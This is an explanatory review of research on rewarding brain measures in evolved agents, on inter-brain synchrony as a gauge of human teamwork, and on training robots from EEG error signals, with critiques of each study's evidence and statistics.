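In block catching, five of the eight measurements made populations improve faster and reach higher average performance. Potential brain size and sparseness worked best. Rewarding density gave worse results than rewarding performance alone.

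The two measures of connections had the opposite effects in the random-number task, where density helped and sparseness hurt. Schossau and colleagues suggest that agents need new connections in both tasks, but that evolution should quickly remove the superfluous ones in block catching and keep them in the random-number task. They proposed this after seeing the results, and a designer can't use it to decide which measure to reward in a third task.

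Neither kind of prediction helped. An agent that reacts directly to its sensors can score well on action prediction, because each reading determines its next move. But both tasks require memory, which makes actions depend less on the latest reading.

The paper's conclusions contradict its results. They list density among the measures that generally improved performance in both tasks, and describe sparseness as less helpful. According to the results section, density did worse than the control in block catching, while sparseness was one of the two best measures. The conclusions also omit potential brain size, which the results section describes as the best accelerator of evolution. The results section is probably more reliable, because it covers each task in more detail and its later discussion also treats the effect of density as dependent on the task.

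The chart of how many agents achieved a perfect score is inconclusive. Its caption mentions five experimental conditions, but the chart shows nine, and only one of them has an asterisk for statistical significance. The conclusions cite this chart as evidence about both tasks, although the paper defines a perfect score only for block catching. The vertical axis ends at 35, so if the chart counts one agent per run, even the best version of the fitness function failed to produce a perfect agent in more than 70% of its 128 runs.

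The experiment is therefore evidence that some neuro-correlates can help a genetic algorithm on some tasks, but it is weaker evidence for the exact ranking.

### Rewarding the brain without the task

Schossau and colleagues also selected agents on a neuro-correlate alone. Each neuro-correlate rose, as expected. In the random-number task, only information integration had a measurable effect on performance, and that effect was very small.

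This result shows why they multiplied the neuro-correlate by performance instead of replacing performance with it. A network can hold information about an approaching threat without causing the agent to move away. An agent needs memory and integration for a hard task, but it can also have them without using them.

It also suggests that these neuro-correlates were poor proxies for performance, as the researchers wanted. If a neuro-correlate predicted performance perfectly, adding it to the fitness function would provide no new information for selection. The neuro-correlates were useful in the formula because they distinguished between agents with the same score.

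The neuro-correlate was a process helper, but unlike the distance score in Nelson and Grant's maze game, it stayed in the fitness formula throughout. Selection could therefore still favour an agent that performed slightly worse but had a better-rated network. Schossau and colleagues looked at performance separately when they compared the final agents.

### Agents evolved for neural complexity alone

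In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) used a measurement of the brain as the entire fitness function. They wanted to know whether interacting with another agent can make an agent's neural activity more complex.

The agents were simulated round robots on an empty plane. Each could emit a sound, hear the other's sound through two sensors and drive two motors. Its behaviour depended on a core of only two neurons. The fitness function measured entropy, which is high when the neurons' activity is spread evenly over many different states. It gave no points for approaching, communicating or any other behaviour.

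Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020), in *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction*, describe the calculation for a later version of the model. They divided each neuron's output into 100 ranges, so that every combination of ranges formed a cell, and counted how often the activity fell into each cell. The normalised entropy is

H = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ / log N

where qᵢ is the share of readings in cell i and N is the number of cells. If activity never leaves one cell, H is 0. If it visits all cells equally often, H is 1.

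Candadai and colleagues ran evolution 100 times with pairs of agents and 100 times with single agents, for 500 generations each. The pairs reached significantly higher entropy. In one of the best pairs, the agents scored 0.76 and 0.88. They repeatedly moved towards and away from each other in a coordinated pattern, although the fitness function did not include movement.

Without changing input, two neurons of this kind can only settle down or repeat a cycle. More complicated activity needs at least three interacting quantities. When two agents respond to each other, each agent's neurons become part of a larger system that includes the other agent's neurons and the distance between the agents.

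When the researchers switched off the agents' sensors, those that had evolved in pairs had lower entropy than those that had evolved alone. Evolution had made the paired agents depend on their partners rather than become more complex on their own.

### Replacing the partner with a recording

To test whether a partner helps only by providing a complicated sound to react to, Candadai and colleagues replaced one agent in each pair with a "ghost" that replayed its movements from an earlier trial and ignored the other agent. The live agent's entropy fell in most cases, and dropped to 0.47 in the pair that had scored 0.76 and 0.88.

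This shows that the agents relied on a responsive partner, but not that high entropy requires one, because these agents had evolved with such a partner and were then tested under different conditions. The agents that had evolved alone were also easy to beat in the comparison, since they had no input.

Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues therefore evolved agents in the presence of a ghost from the start, and gave the agents three neurons instead of two. Agents that evolved with a ghost reached significantly higher neural entropy than agents that evolved in responsive pairs, but their movements were less complex, as measured by how irregularly their heading changed.

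The comparison used 100 runs for responsive pairs but only ten with a ghost, which was a recording from the best of the responsive pairs. Even so, it shows that an agent can score highly on neural entropy without interacting with anyone. A designer who used neural entropy as a proxy for social engagement could get agents that listen to a rich recording.

Entropy is also a questionable measure of complexity. The formula ignores the order of the readings, so pure noise that visited every cell equally often would score 1. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that maximising entropy might seem to encourage randomness. They defend the measure by citing earlier studies that linked higher neural entropy to better cognitive performance, and supplement it with an estimate of how many independent quantities are needed to describe the activity over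 time.

In their experiment, two-neuron agents evolved in pairs had about the same entropy as three-neuron agents evolved alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten runs per group, this is only weak evidence that the entropies were equal.

### Examining the network after evolution

Researchers can also leave the network out of the fitness function and examine it afterwards. In *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication*, Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf (2021) evolved agents that had to eat plants and escape predators. Fitness was the agent's energy at death multiplied by its survival time. The fittest agent's network developed oscillations, which were faster near food than near predators, although fitness did not depend on them directly.

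The researchers then evolved pairs of agents that could emit and smell a new scent. If either agent died, the simulation removed both. The researchers expected the pairs to use their oscillations to signal food or danger. The pairs did evolve communication. Those that could use the scent were fitter than those that could not, and cutting the connections they used to communicate lowered their fitness.

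The pairs signalled by repeatedly approaching each other and changing these movements slightly to reach food or avoid predators, which was simpler than signalling with their oscillations. A recording of the networks would have shown both the oscillations and the communication. Cutting the connections showed that the scent caused the benefit.

### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, looked for activity shared by two interacting brains. Earlier studies had found such correlations in people and other animals. Zhang and colleagues recorded individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice, then applied the same analysis to artificial agents.

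The analysis finds the weighted sum of one animal's neurons and the weighted sum of the other's that vary together most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums whose weights are independent of those in earlier pairs. The researchers compared the results with controls in which they had shifted one animal's recording in time. They called a pair a shared dimension if its sums varied together more strongly than those in 97.5% of the controls. Activity outside the shared dimensions was unique to one animal.

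When the mice could interact, they shared about 30% of the variation in one type of inhibitory neuron, compared with about 5% in excitatory neurons. When a solid divider separated them, they had no significant shared dimensions. Coordinated movement explained only part of the shared activity. Another part reflected what the partner was doing while the mouse itself did something unrelated.

Pairs that spent more time attacking had more shared activity in their inhibitory neurons. The researchers suggest that fighting requires close attention to the opponent. A fitness function that rewarded shared activity as a sign of good relations could therefore favour fights.

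The artificial agents were a chaser and an explorer on a 10-by-10 grid. The explorer earned rewards for visiting new squares, and the chaser for colliding with the explorer. Each could see a 7-by-7 area and had its own recurrent network of 256 units, whose activity carries over from one step to the next. The researchers trained ten pairs by reinforcement learning. They also trained control agents that earned no reward for social interaction and could not see each other.

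The chasers learned to follow the explorers, and their networks developed significantly more shared dimensions than those of the control agents. Letting the control agents see each other produced almost no shared dimensions, so the shared activity did not come merely from similar views of the grid. Shared activity also appeared in three other environments with different mixtures of cooperation and competition.

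Chasers whose networks carried more information about the explorer's behaviour made more collisions. This information is therefore a useful predictor of how well an agent chases, but we cannot tell from a correlation whether the chaser needs it.

### Removing the shared activity

To find out, Zhang and colleagues removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's network. At each step, they replaced its activity h with

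h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

The columns of P are the ten directions to remove, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves activity unchanged. The formula subtracts the part of the activity that lies along those directions. The program then used h′ to choose the chaser's next move.

The chasers had significantly fewer collisions, kept the explorer in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of other activity, chosen at random, did not significantly reduce social behaviour, so the effect was not just the result of damaging the network.

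The experiment shows that the chaser needed the activity in those dimensions to chase, but not that this activity had to match the explorer's. This is a narrower conclusion than that of UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, which calls the result direct evidence that synchronised neural patterns "causally drive social interactions".

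The shared dimensions contained information about the explorer's behaviour. Removing them probably made it harder for the chaser to tell where the explorer was going, so it chased badly. On this explanation, the two networks are synchronised because one agent is tracking the other, and the synchrony itself has no effect on the chase. Removing random activity does not rule this out, because that activity may have contained much less information about the explorer. A better control would remove activity that contained as much of this information but was not synchronised with the explorer's network.

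Such precise changes are difficult to make in living animals, and Zhang and colleagues did not attempt them in the mice. *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* reports that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, contributes causally to cooperation in mice. This finding does not show whether matching activity in two brains has an effect of its own.

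Using shared activity as a fitness function would require different evidence. Removing a component of that activity shows whether a trained agent needs it, but an optimiser would try to increase shared activity, starting with agents that may have no social behaviour. Schossau and colleagues selected agents on a neuro-correlate alone, and performance hardly improved. The equivalent test here would reward two untrained agents only for shared activity, then count how often one approached the other. They might never do so, because two networks can also synchronise by responding to the same flashing light.

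## Brain activity as a measure of human social effectiveness

Zhang and colleagues found shared neural activity in pairs of mice and in pairs of artificial agents. People who work together show it too, and some researchers have proposed using it to measure how well a team works. Sensors on people's heads can record throughout the work, whereas questionnaires usually come afterward. Researchers would use the brain activity to score the people themselves rather than to reward a robot.

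A useful score has to be higher for teams that succeed than for teams that fail. Similarity in brain activity doesn't meet this standard if it only reflects cooperation, because unsuccessful teams cooperate too. Cooperation does seem to have a large effect. A meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) of thirteen experiments found that people's brain activity was about two standard deviations more similar during cooperation than in comparison conditions. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and they don't show whether better teams have more similar brain activity than worse ones.

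### Recording several brains at once

Hyperscanning means recording the brain activity of two or more people at the same time. Inter-brain synchrony is the statistical similarity between their signals over time. Nothing passes directly from one brain to another, so the similarity has to come from what the people see, hear and do.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that large groups of neurons produce. It can detect changes within thousandths of a second, but blinks, head movements and speech create electrical noise that can hide the signal. Experimenters therefore often ask people not to talk, which is a drawback in a study of social behaviour.

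Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light into the head and measures how much comes back. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the light differently from oxygen-poor blood. An active part of the brain receives more oxygen-rich blood, but the increase takes several seconds, so the method misses fast rhythms. It is less disrupted by talking and movement.

Researchers use the word "synchrony" for both kinds of measurement, although the rhythms can be very different. The EEG experiment described below used rhythms of 1 to 20 cycles per second, while the near-infrared experiment used rhythms of about a minute or longer per cycle.

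### How to calculate synchrony

Reinero, Dikker and Van Bavel (2020), in *Inter-brain synchrony in teams predicts collective performance*, measured synchrony as coherence. At any given frequency, a signal has a size and a phase, which is its position within the current cycle. A complex number can represent both. The coherence of two people's signals is

C = |Σ X·Y*| / √(Σ|X|² × Σ|Y|²)

Here X and Y describe the two signals in successive time windows, and the sums run over all the windows. The star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase of Y, so the phase of each product is the lag between the two signals.

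If two signals always have the same size, coherence measures how steady the lag between them is. If one always trails the other by a quarter of a cycle, coherence is 1, even though they never peak together. If the lag is zero half the time and a quarter of a cycle the other half, coherence is about 0.71. If the lags are spread evenly round the cycle, coherence is 0.

Coherence calculated from a single stretch of time is always 1, because one lag cannot vary. Short recordings can therefore produce high values by chance, and a coherence of 0.3 means little unless researchers know the value unrelated signals would produce. Reinero and colleagues averaged coherence over six electrode positions and all the pairs in a group, then calculated its change from a resting period at the start.

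Most near-infrared studies use wavelet coherence, which shows how coherence changes during a task. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation. The method slides it along each recording to find the size and phase of the signal at each moment, and repeats this with stretched and compressed versions for other frequencies. It then calculates coherence from neighbouring moments. The result is a map of coherence values between 0 and 1, with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

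In *Trajectories of interbrain synchrony during teamwork*, Réveillé, Vergotte and colleagues (2025) used this method with pairs of strangers who worked together for 30 minutes. They excluded the edges of the map, where the wavelet runs past the end of the recording, and the frequencies of heartbeat and breathing. From what remained, they chose the band from 0.010 to 0.018 cycles per second, which had the highest coherence. One cycle takes 56 to 100 seconds, so the task contained only 18 to 32 cycles.

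As a baseline for unrelated signals, each virtual pair combined one person's recording with that of someone from a different real pair. These partners had done the same task but had never worked together.

| Brain region | Real pairs | Virtual pairs | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
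| Left temporoparietal junction | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Right temporoparietal junction | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Left frontopolar cortex | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Right frontopolar cortex | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 (not significant) |

The prefrontal regions, behind the forehead, contribute to planning and decisions. The temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, helps people work out what others are thinking. In four of the six regions, real pairs had reliably higher coherence than virtual ones, but the virtual pairs' coherence was at least five-sixths as high, so most of the measured coherence is unrelated to the partner. Réveillé and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a frequency band and testing it on the same data can exaggerate an effect.

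### Synchrony from a shared stimulus

Two strangers watching the same film in separate rooms can have similar brain activity because they see and hear the same things at the same moments. This is the shared-stimulus confound, in which similarity that looks like a result of interaction may come from a common input. Hamilton (2026) distinguishes the two with stricter terms from physics, using "true synchronisation" for two rhythms that lock together by influencing each other and "entrainment" for rhythms driven by an outside signal such as a musical beat.

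Virtual pairs solve part of the problem. If the task itself makes everyone's brain activity rise after five minutes, virtual pairs will show this too. But when one real partner says "turn left", both hear the words at the same moment, while the members of a virtual pair heard different conversations. Higher coherence in real pairs could therefore mean only that both partners heard the same voices.

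Partners also tend to move and speak in coordinated ways, which affects their brain activity. *Multimodal interpersonal synchrony*, a meta-analysis of 37 samples with 1,342 people, found a correlation of 0.32 between neural and behavioural synchrony. Behavioural synchrony therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in neural synchrony, so brain recordings do not simply duplicate measurements of behaviour. The remaining 90% includes noise and the effects of shared input, as well as anything that matters for teamwork.

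Attention can also confound a comparison between successful and unsuccessful pairs. Partners who pay closer attention to the screen will have more similar brain responses to it, and they may also do better at the task. Synchrony would then predict success only because it measured attention. Measuring each person's attention separately might predict success just as well.

### Synchrony and team performance

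Reinero and colleagues recruited 174 students in 44 groups, nearly all of four people. Half the groups worked as teams. They chose a team name, tapped a beat together and could share $200 if they ranked in the top 5% of teams. In the other groups, the students sat at the same table but competed as individuals for $50 each.

All the groups worked through the same six tasks at the same time, including recalling a photograph, unscrambling words, solving a sudoku and ranking items for surviving a plane crash in winter. Team members edited a shared document and sent each other messages, because talking would have disturbed the EEG.

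Synchrony was not detectably higher in teams than among the competing individuals, but teams with higher synchrony performed better. For each standard deviation increase in synchrony, the predicted change in performance was 0.20 standard deviations higher for teams than for individuals. If higher synchrony went with slightly worse performance among individuals, the gain for teams alone was less than 0.20.

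After the tasks, the students rated how much they valued, liked and felt connected to their group. These ratings did not predict performance, and neither did the students' generosity in a game with money or their skill at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Reinero and colleagues conclude that synchrony can be informative where people's own reports are not. The comparison favoured synchrony, however, because they measured it during each task but took the ratings only once, so the ratings could not explain why a team did well at sudoku and badly at brainstorming.

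They also checked the result by shuffling the synchrony values at random, after which the relationship was no longer significant. This check is weak because random values fail to reach significance about 95% of the time, so one shuffle would probably have had the same outcome even if the original result had been a fluke. The better reason for caution is that only 22 of the groups were teams.

A later meta-analysis of 41 studies and 1,326 teams found that synchrony was positively associated with the make-up of the team, the way its members worked together, and their results. This is the best evidence that synchrony and success are related. But the average combines many tasks, brain regions and methods of calculation, so it doesn't show which measurement a designer should use. Researchers who can choose among several regions and frequencies also have several chances to find a positive result.

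Preregistration reduces this freedom, because researchers publish their hypotheses and methods in advance. Réveillé and colleagues preregistered their study of 40 pairs. One partner, the guide, saw a map with a path. The other, the drawer, saw the same map without the path and tried to reproduce it by steering a slowly moving cursor. A curtain hid each partner's screen from the other, but they could talk freely. Their score was the total distance between the drawn path and the correct one, measured ten times a second.

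The researchers expected synchrony to rise during the task, and to rise more in pairs that drew more accurately. On average, synchrony did not change. It rose in some pairs and fell in others, but these differences did not predict accuracy. In an additional analysis, the average level of synchrony did not predict accuracy either.

This result does not rule out an effect as small as the one Reinero and colleagues reported. With 40 pairs, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a relationship that explained 17% of the variation in performance, or a correlation of about 0.41. A correlation of 0.20 explains 4%, and a study would need about 194 pairs to have the same chance of detecting it. Few hyperscanning studies are close to that size, and Reinero and colleagues put the median at 33 people.

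### Worse Tetris with more synchrony

Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists find a teamwork paradox*, reports that Tan, Leuk and Teo found a relationship in the opposite direction. They used near-infrared light to record brain activity in 33 pairs of strangers playing Tetris, a game in which players fit falling blocks together to complete rows. In the shared version, one player moved each block left or right and the other rotated it. They could not speak, so each had to anticipate the other's moves.

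Synchrony was much higher when the partners shared a game than when each played alone. However, pairs with more synchrony in the prefrontal cortex made fewer combination moves, which complete several rows at once. Dolan does not give the size of this relationship. According to the article's headline, synchronised brains perform worse at complex tasks. The researchers counted both completed rows and combination moves, but the article reports a relationship with synchrony only for combination moves.

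Synchrony may have reflected effort. Partners who found each other hard to predict may both have had to concentrate, which would have made their brain activity more alike while they played badly. If so, a designer who used synchrony as a score would reward pairs for struggling.

The shared-stimulus confound is also particularly serious here, because both players in the shared game watched the same blocks fall on the same screen, whereas in the solo games each player watched different blocks. Dolan describes a control that would help, in which two people watch a recording of a game without playing it.

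Results from other activities also vary. *You Are Always on My Mind* describes an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which mothers and their five- and six-year-old children put together tangram puzzles. Pairs with more synchrony were more successful. *Brain to brain musical interaction*, a review of 32 studies of people making or listening to music, concludes that synchrony and collaborative behaviour are "not simply positively correlated".

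### Attempts to change synchrony

Synchrony can be a measure of success without causing it. But if synchrony does help people cooperate, there is more reason to expect it to predict success in untested tasks. To test whether it helps, researchers have to change synchrony and measure the effect on performance.

Tan, Leuk and Teo tried this with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic fields to make part of the brain temporarily more or less active. Each pair came for three sessions. One partner received stimulation intended to slow activity in the right temporoparietal junction before one session, stimulation intended to boost it before another, and no stimulation for the remaining session.

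Neither kind of stimulation changed synchrony or performance, so the experiment could not show what effect a change in synchrony would have. The researchers suggest that the other partner's brain may have adapted. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect, since Soutschek and Mattes found only small to moderate effects on behaviour when they combined 94 papers on stimulating this region during social tasks.

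*Sensory multi-brain stimulation enhances dyadic cooperative behavior* (2025) reports more success with a different method. Pairs received rhythmic stimulation through two senses, at 16 or 40 cycles per second, while control pairs did the same cooperative task without it. Stimulation raised synchrony at these frequencies, most clearly at 16 cycles per second, and partners stayed coordinated for longer. The paper concludes that synchrony causes cooperative success.

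The experiment shows that rhythmic stimulation can help people coordinate, but synchrony may not be the reason. The researchers deliberately used the shared-stimulus confound, giving both partners the same input to create synchrony. That input could also have made each person more alert or given both a common beat for timing their responses, advantages the control pairs lacked.

A better control would give both partners equally strong stimulation but vary the timing separately for each. Delaying one partner's rhythm by a constant amount would not be enough, because coherence depends only on how steady the lag is. If partners with unrelated rhythms coordinated just as well, synchrony would not explain the improvement.

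The paper makes the stronger claim that neural attunement between partners is "necessary" for effective joint behaviour. Improved cooperation could show that additional synchrony helps, but the researchers would have to remove synchrony and see cooperation fail to show that it is necessary.

The two experiments do not contradict each other, since only one managed to change synchrony. They do not establish whether synchrony contributes to cooperation or merely accompanies it.

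### Predicting a teammate's next move

People on a good team often do different things at the same time. *Physiologically informed predictability of a teammate's future actions forecasts team performance* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured whether a teammate's actions were predictable rather than similar.

In the virtual-reality task, three people flew a spacecraft through a series of rings on the way back to Earth. One controlled its left–right direction, one its up–down direction and one its thrust. Each looked out of a different window, so nobody had the full view. The team's score was the number of rings it passed through.

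The researchers trained a neural network on recordings of brain activity, pupil size, gaze and use of the controls. It used one second of data from two of the pilots, along with the spacecraft's path, to predict the third pilot's control actions in the next half-second. The researchers measured predictability as the correlation between the predicted and actual actions, averaged over the three pilots.

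| Measure | Teams with usable data | Coefficient for team performance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 10 | 3.20 | below 0.001 |
| Synchrony of speech | 7 | 1.63 | 0.039 |
| Synchrony of EEG | 9 | 0.11 | 0.845 |
| Synchrony of pupil size | 14 | −0.73 | 0.328 |
| Synchrony of control actions | 17 | −1.01 | 0.072 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Predictability had by far the clearest relationship with performance, and EEG synchrony had almost none. The coefficients are harder to compare because each gives the effect of a one-unit change, which may be common for one measure and rare for another. With nine teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of EEG synchrony.

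Predictability may be partly a result of good performance. If a team has lined the spacecraft up with the next ring, the pilots need to do very little, and a program can predict their actions from the path alone. A team that is about to miss has to make sudden corrections. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare teams with equally well-positioned spacecraft. Performance also improved over the three sessions while predictability stayed about the same, so predictability did not account for the improvement.

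The result is weak evidence about brain activity in particular, because the network also received the pilots' gaze and control movements. Testing the network without the EEG would show how much the EEG contributed. Other researchers have found a similar relationship without recording the brain. In *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, partners took turns hitting a ball, and their eye movements showed where each expected it to go. Partners coordinated better when their predictions about their own actions were more alike.

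### Adapting to an opponent

Brain activity can also reveal something about a single person's social thinking. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) studied how people infer an opponent's reasoning. Of the 553 participants, 97 played inside a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain. Fifty of them were in the main experiment and 47 in a replication.

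The participants played repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player has often chosen rock. A level-0 player keeps choosing it without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player expects rock and chooses paper. A level-2 player expects paper and chooses scissors. To win, a player has to identify the opponent's level and reason one step further.

Participants in the scanner played against programs that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds, though they believed their opponents were people. About 80% of participants adapted successfully to all three levels.

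The researchers used a mathematical model to infer from each player's choices how likely the player thought each level was. After every round, they calculated the size of the change in this belief. The usual formula is

D = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the player gave to level k before the round and qₖ is the probability afterwards. A player who starts by giving two levels equal probability and then becomes 90% sure of one has a D of about 0.37. If the next round makes the player 92% sure, D is only about 0.002.

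Buergi and colleagues then trained a program to predict D from brain activity, each time testing it on a participant whose data they had left out of training. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.82 within each participant and was 0.49 across everyone's pooled data. In the replication, the same program achieved an average correlation of 0.67 without retraining.

The scans therefore predicted the model's estimate of how much a player had changed their mind about the opponent's reasoning, but not who would win or how well anyone dealt with people outside the game. The lower pooled correlation also matters for a social measure, because comparing people requires values that mean the same thing for each person.

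D measures how much a player changes their mind, not whether the change is a good one. It can be high for a player who keeps switching between wrong ideas and low for one who has already identified the opponent correctly. D fell over the course of a game as players settled on an answer. Using average D as a score for social skill could therefore reward indecision.

Another quantity in the model, a player's sensitivity to evidence about the opponent's level, is closer to an ability. It strongly affected success in simulations. In players with higher sensitivity, activity in the right temporoparietal junction was more closely linked to activity in 11 of 15 other regions involved in social thinking. Nine of these links appeared again in the replication. But the researchers calculated sensitivity from the players' choices, so anyone with a record of the game can estimate it without a scanner.

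Buergi and colleagues hope that the brain pattern could eventually help diagnose conditions such as autism. They note that they tested it only in rock-paper-scissors, which does not require some of the abilities involved in understanding others, such as emotional empathy.

### What a correlation of 0.20 is worth

The clearest estimate of the relationship between synchrony and team performance is the 0.20 that Reinero and colleagues found. If this were the correlation among teams, and both quantities followed a bell curve, the more synchronised of two teams would perform better about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An employer or researcher comparing hundreds of teams might find this advantage useful, but it is far too weak for judging a single team.

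Whether inter-brain synchrony goes with better or worse performance may depend on how a team divides its work. The positive results from Reinero and colleagues and from the tangram study come from tasks where everyone could work on the same problem in the same way. The guide and drawer, the two Tetris players and the three pilots all had different jobs, and in those studies inter-brain synchrony had either no detectable relationship with performance or a negative one. Teams of pilots did better when their speech was more synchronised, but tended to do slightly worse when they used their controls in similar ways.

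This would make sense if synchrony mainly shows that people are doing the same thing, which helps only when the task calls for it. However, the pattern comes from a handful of studies that also differed in their equipment and calculations. A direct test would be to give the same teams one task with identical roles and another with separate roles, and compare the correlations.

All these tasks already had a score, such as rings passed or distance from a path, which the researchers needed to check whether brain activity predicted success. A designer who has such a score can use it directly. Synchrony would be more useful for measuring conversations that have no score, but researchers would first need another way to tell which conversations had gone well.

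## Training a robot from a person's brain signals

In some experiments, a robot learns from a reward based on a person's brain activity. The person watches the robot while a program searches their EEG for a response that tends to follow mistakes. Unlike inter-brain synchrony, this response comes from one person and follows a particular action, so the program can identify which action to discourage. The person doesn't have to press a button, and nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour.

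### The error-related potential

An error-related potential is a change in scalp voltage shortly after a person notices a mistake. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, trace it to experiments in the early 1990s in which people made errors in choice tasks. Watching a machine make a mistake produces a similar involuntary response.

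Electrodes record this response in the EEG, and a program cuts out the stretch of signal that follows each action. A classifier, also called a decoder, uses that stretch to label the action right or wrong. A simple rule turns the label into a reward, such as +1 or −1, which the learning algorithm uses to update the policy.

The second step is the hardest because the decoder has to classify each action from a single recording, while researchers usually average many recordings to see the potential clearly. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed over a decade of work and found consistent evidence that single recordings can be decoded.

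Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* that the brain's error response indicates that something was wrong, but not what the person wanted instead. If a device can only move left or right, an error after it moves left implies that right was correct, but with four directions, three possibilities remain. Reinforcement learning can still use this signal because it needs only a score for the action the device took.

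### Teaching a device to find a target

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) describe how twelve volunteers taught three devices to reach a target. The devices were a cursor on a row of nine squares, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Each arm could move left, right, up or down between 13 positions. The volunteers knew where the target was, but the devices had no information about it.

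To train a decoder for each volunteer, the researchers first showed them about 350 movements, 20% of which went the wrong way. Compared with correct movements, wrong ones produced a voltage peak after about 300 milliseconds and a dip after about 500. The decoders' average accuracy was between 72.5% and 74.3%, depending on the device.

The device then learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the return from each move in each position. After every move, it changed the estimate by

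0.1 × (r + 0.4 × Q′ − Q)

where r is +1 or −1 according to the decoder, 0.4 is the discount rate, and Q′ is the highest estimate for any move from the new position. All estimates started at zero, so one move that the decoder judged correct raised its estimate to 0.1.

In a run of 100 moves, the devices reached between 12 and 13 targets on average, compared with about 2.3 for random movement. The arms did about equally well with targets to the left and right, although the decoder had trained only on targets at the top and bottom.

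Iturrate and colleagues also tried to decode the direction of movement from the same EEG features, and did no better than chance. This helps rule out that the decoder was detecting eye movements.

### Teaching a robot what gestures mean

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used the same response to teach a robot arm what three hand gestures meant. A person gestured for left, right or forward, and the arm chose a movement. An error-related potential in the person's brain signals suggested that the arm had chosen the wrong movement. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one.

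The decoders had an average balanced accuracy of 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors a decoder caught and the share of correct actions it recognised. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because only 11% of the actions in the training data were wrong, so a decoder that called every action correct would have had an accuracy of 89% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

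The simulated arm moved correctly in 89% of 90 trials per person, and the real arm in 92% of 60. The brain signals don't account for all of this accuracy, because the researchers had already trained the program on another person's gestures, with three examples of each and perfect feedback. But in the simulated test, the arm made significantly fewer errors in the second half than in the first, so the program probably also learned from the volunteers.

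The program gave a reward of 1 if the decoder found no error-related potential in either of two overlapping time windows, and 0 otherwise. Checking both windows caused more false alarms but fewer missed errors, which do more harm because they reward the wrong action. For two of the people who trained the real robot arm, the decoder missed about half the errors. The arm made six mistakes with one of them and seven with the other, compared with four or five with each of the others.

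### How many observations make a label reliable

Suppose a decoder is right 75% of the time, and the program takes the majority label after a person watches the same action several times. With three observations, the majority is right 84% of the time, provided that the decoder's mistakes are independent. The chance that all three labels are right is 0.75³, or 42%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42%.

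| Observations | Chance that the majority label is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 19 | 99% |

A robot can learn without repeating every action this often. In the experiment with the arms, observing every move from every position nine times would have taken more than 200 moves, but each run had only 100. If the reward is +1 or −1 and the decoder is right 75% of the time, the average reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for a correct move and −0.5 for a wrong one. The noise halves the difference between them, but the correct move still has the higher average. Q-learning averages out much of the noise because each new reward changes the estimate only slightly.

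Repetition doesn't help if the decoder tends to make the same mistake about the same action. Suppose a fast but correct movement startles the observer, so the decoder labels it an error 70% of the time. A single label is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote of nine labels is right only about 10% of the time. The average reward for this correct movement is −0.4, so more training makes the robot more likely to avoid it.

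The observer's state can also affect many labels at once. Achanccaray and colleagues describe experiments in which mental workload and boredom weakened the response to errors. Nine observations from a bored person may therefore all miss the same error. The two time windows in the gesture experiment weren't independent either, since they shared most of the recording.

### Replayed brain signals

Several recent studies train a simulated robot with previously recorded brain signals. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained an arm to move a can past obstacles. The reward combined the output of a brain-signal decoder with points for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none when the reward used only success and collisions. With a detailed reward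 that also measured how closely it followed an ideal path, the arm succeeded in 54%.

The EEG came from twelve people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, and nobody watched this arm learn. To give useful rewards, the program presumably had to replay error recordings after bad movements and other recordings after good ones, which would require an existing rule for identifying bad movements. The experiment shows that a robot can learn despite the noise in real EEG. It is not evidence that the arm learned human preferences, such as how far to stay from obstacles, although the paper interprets the results this way.

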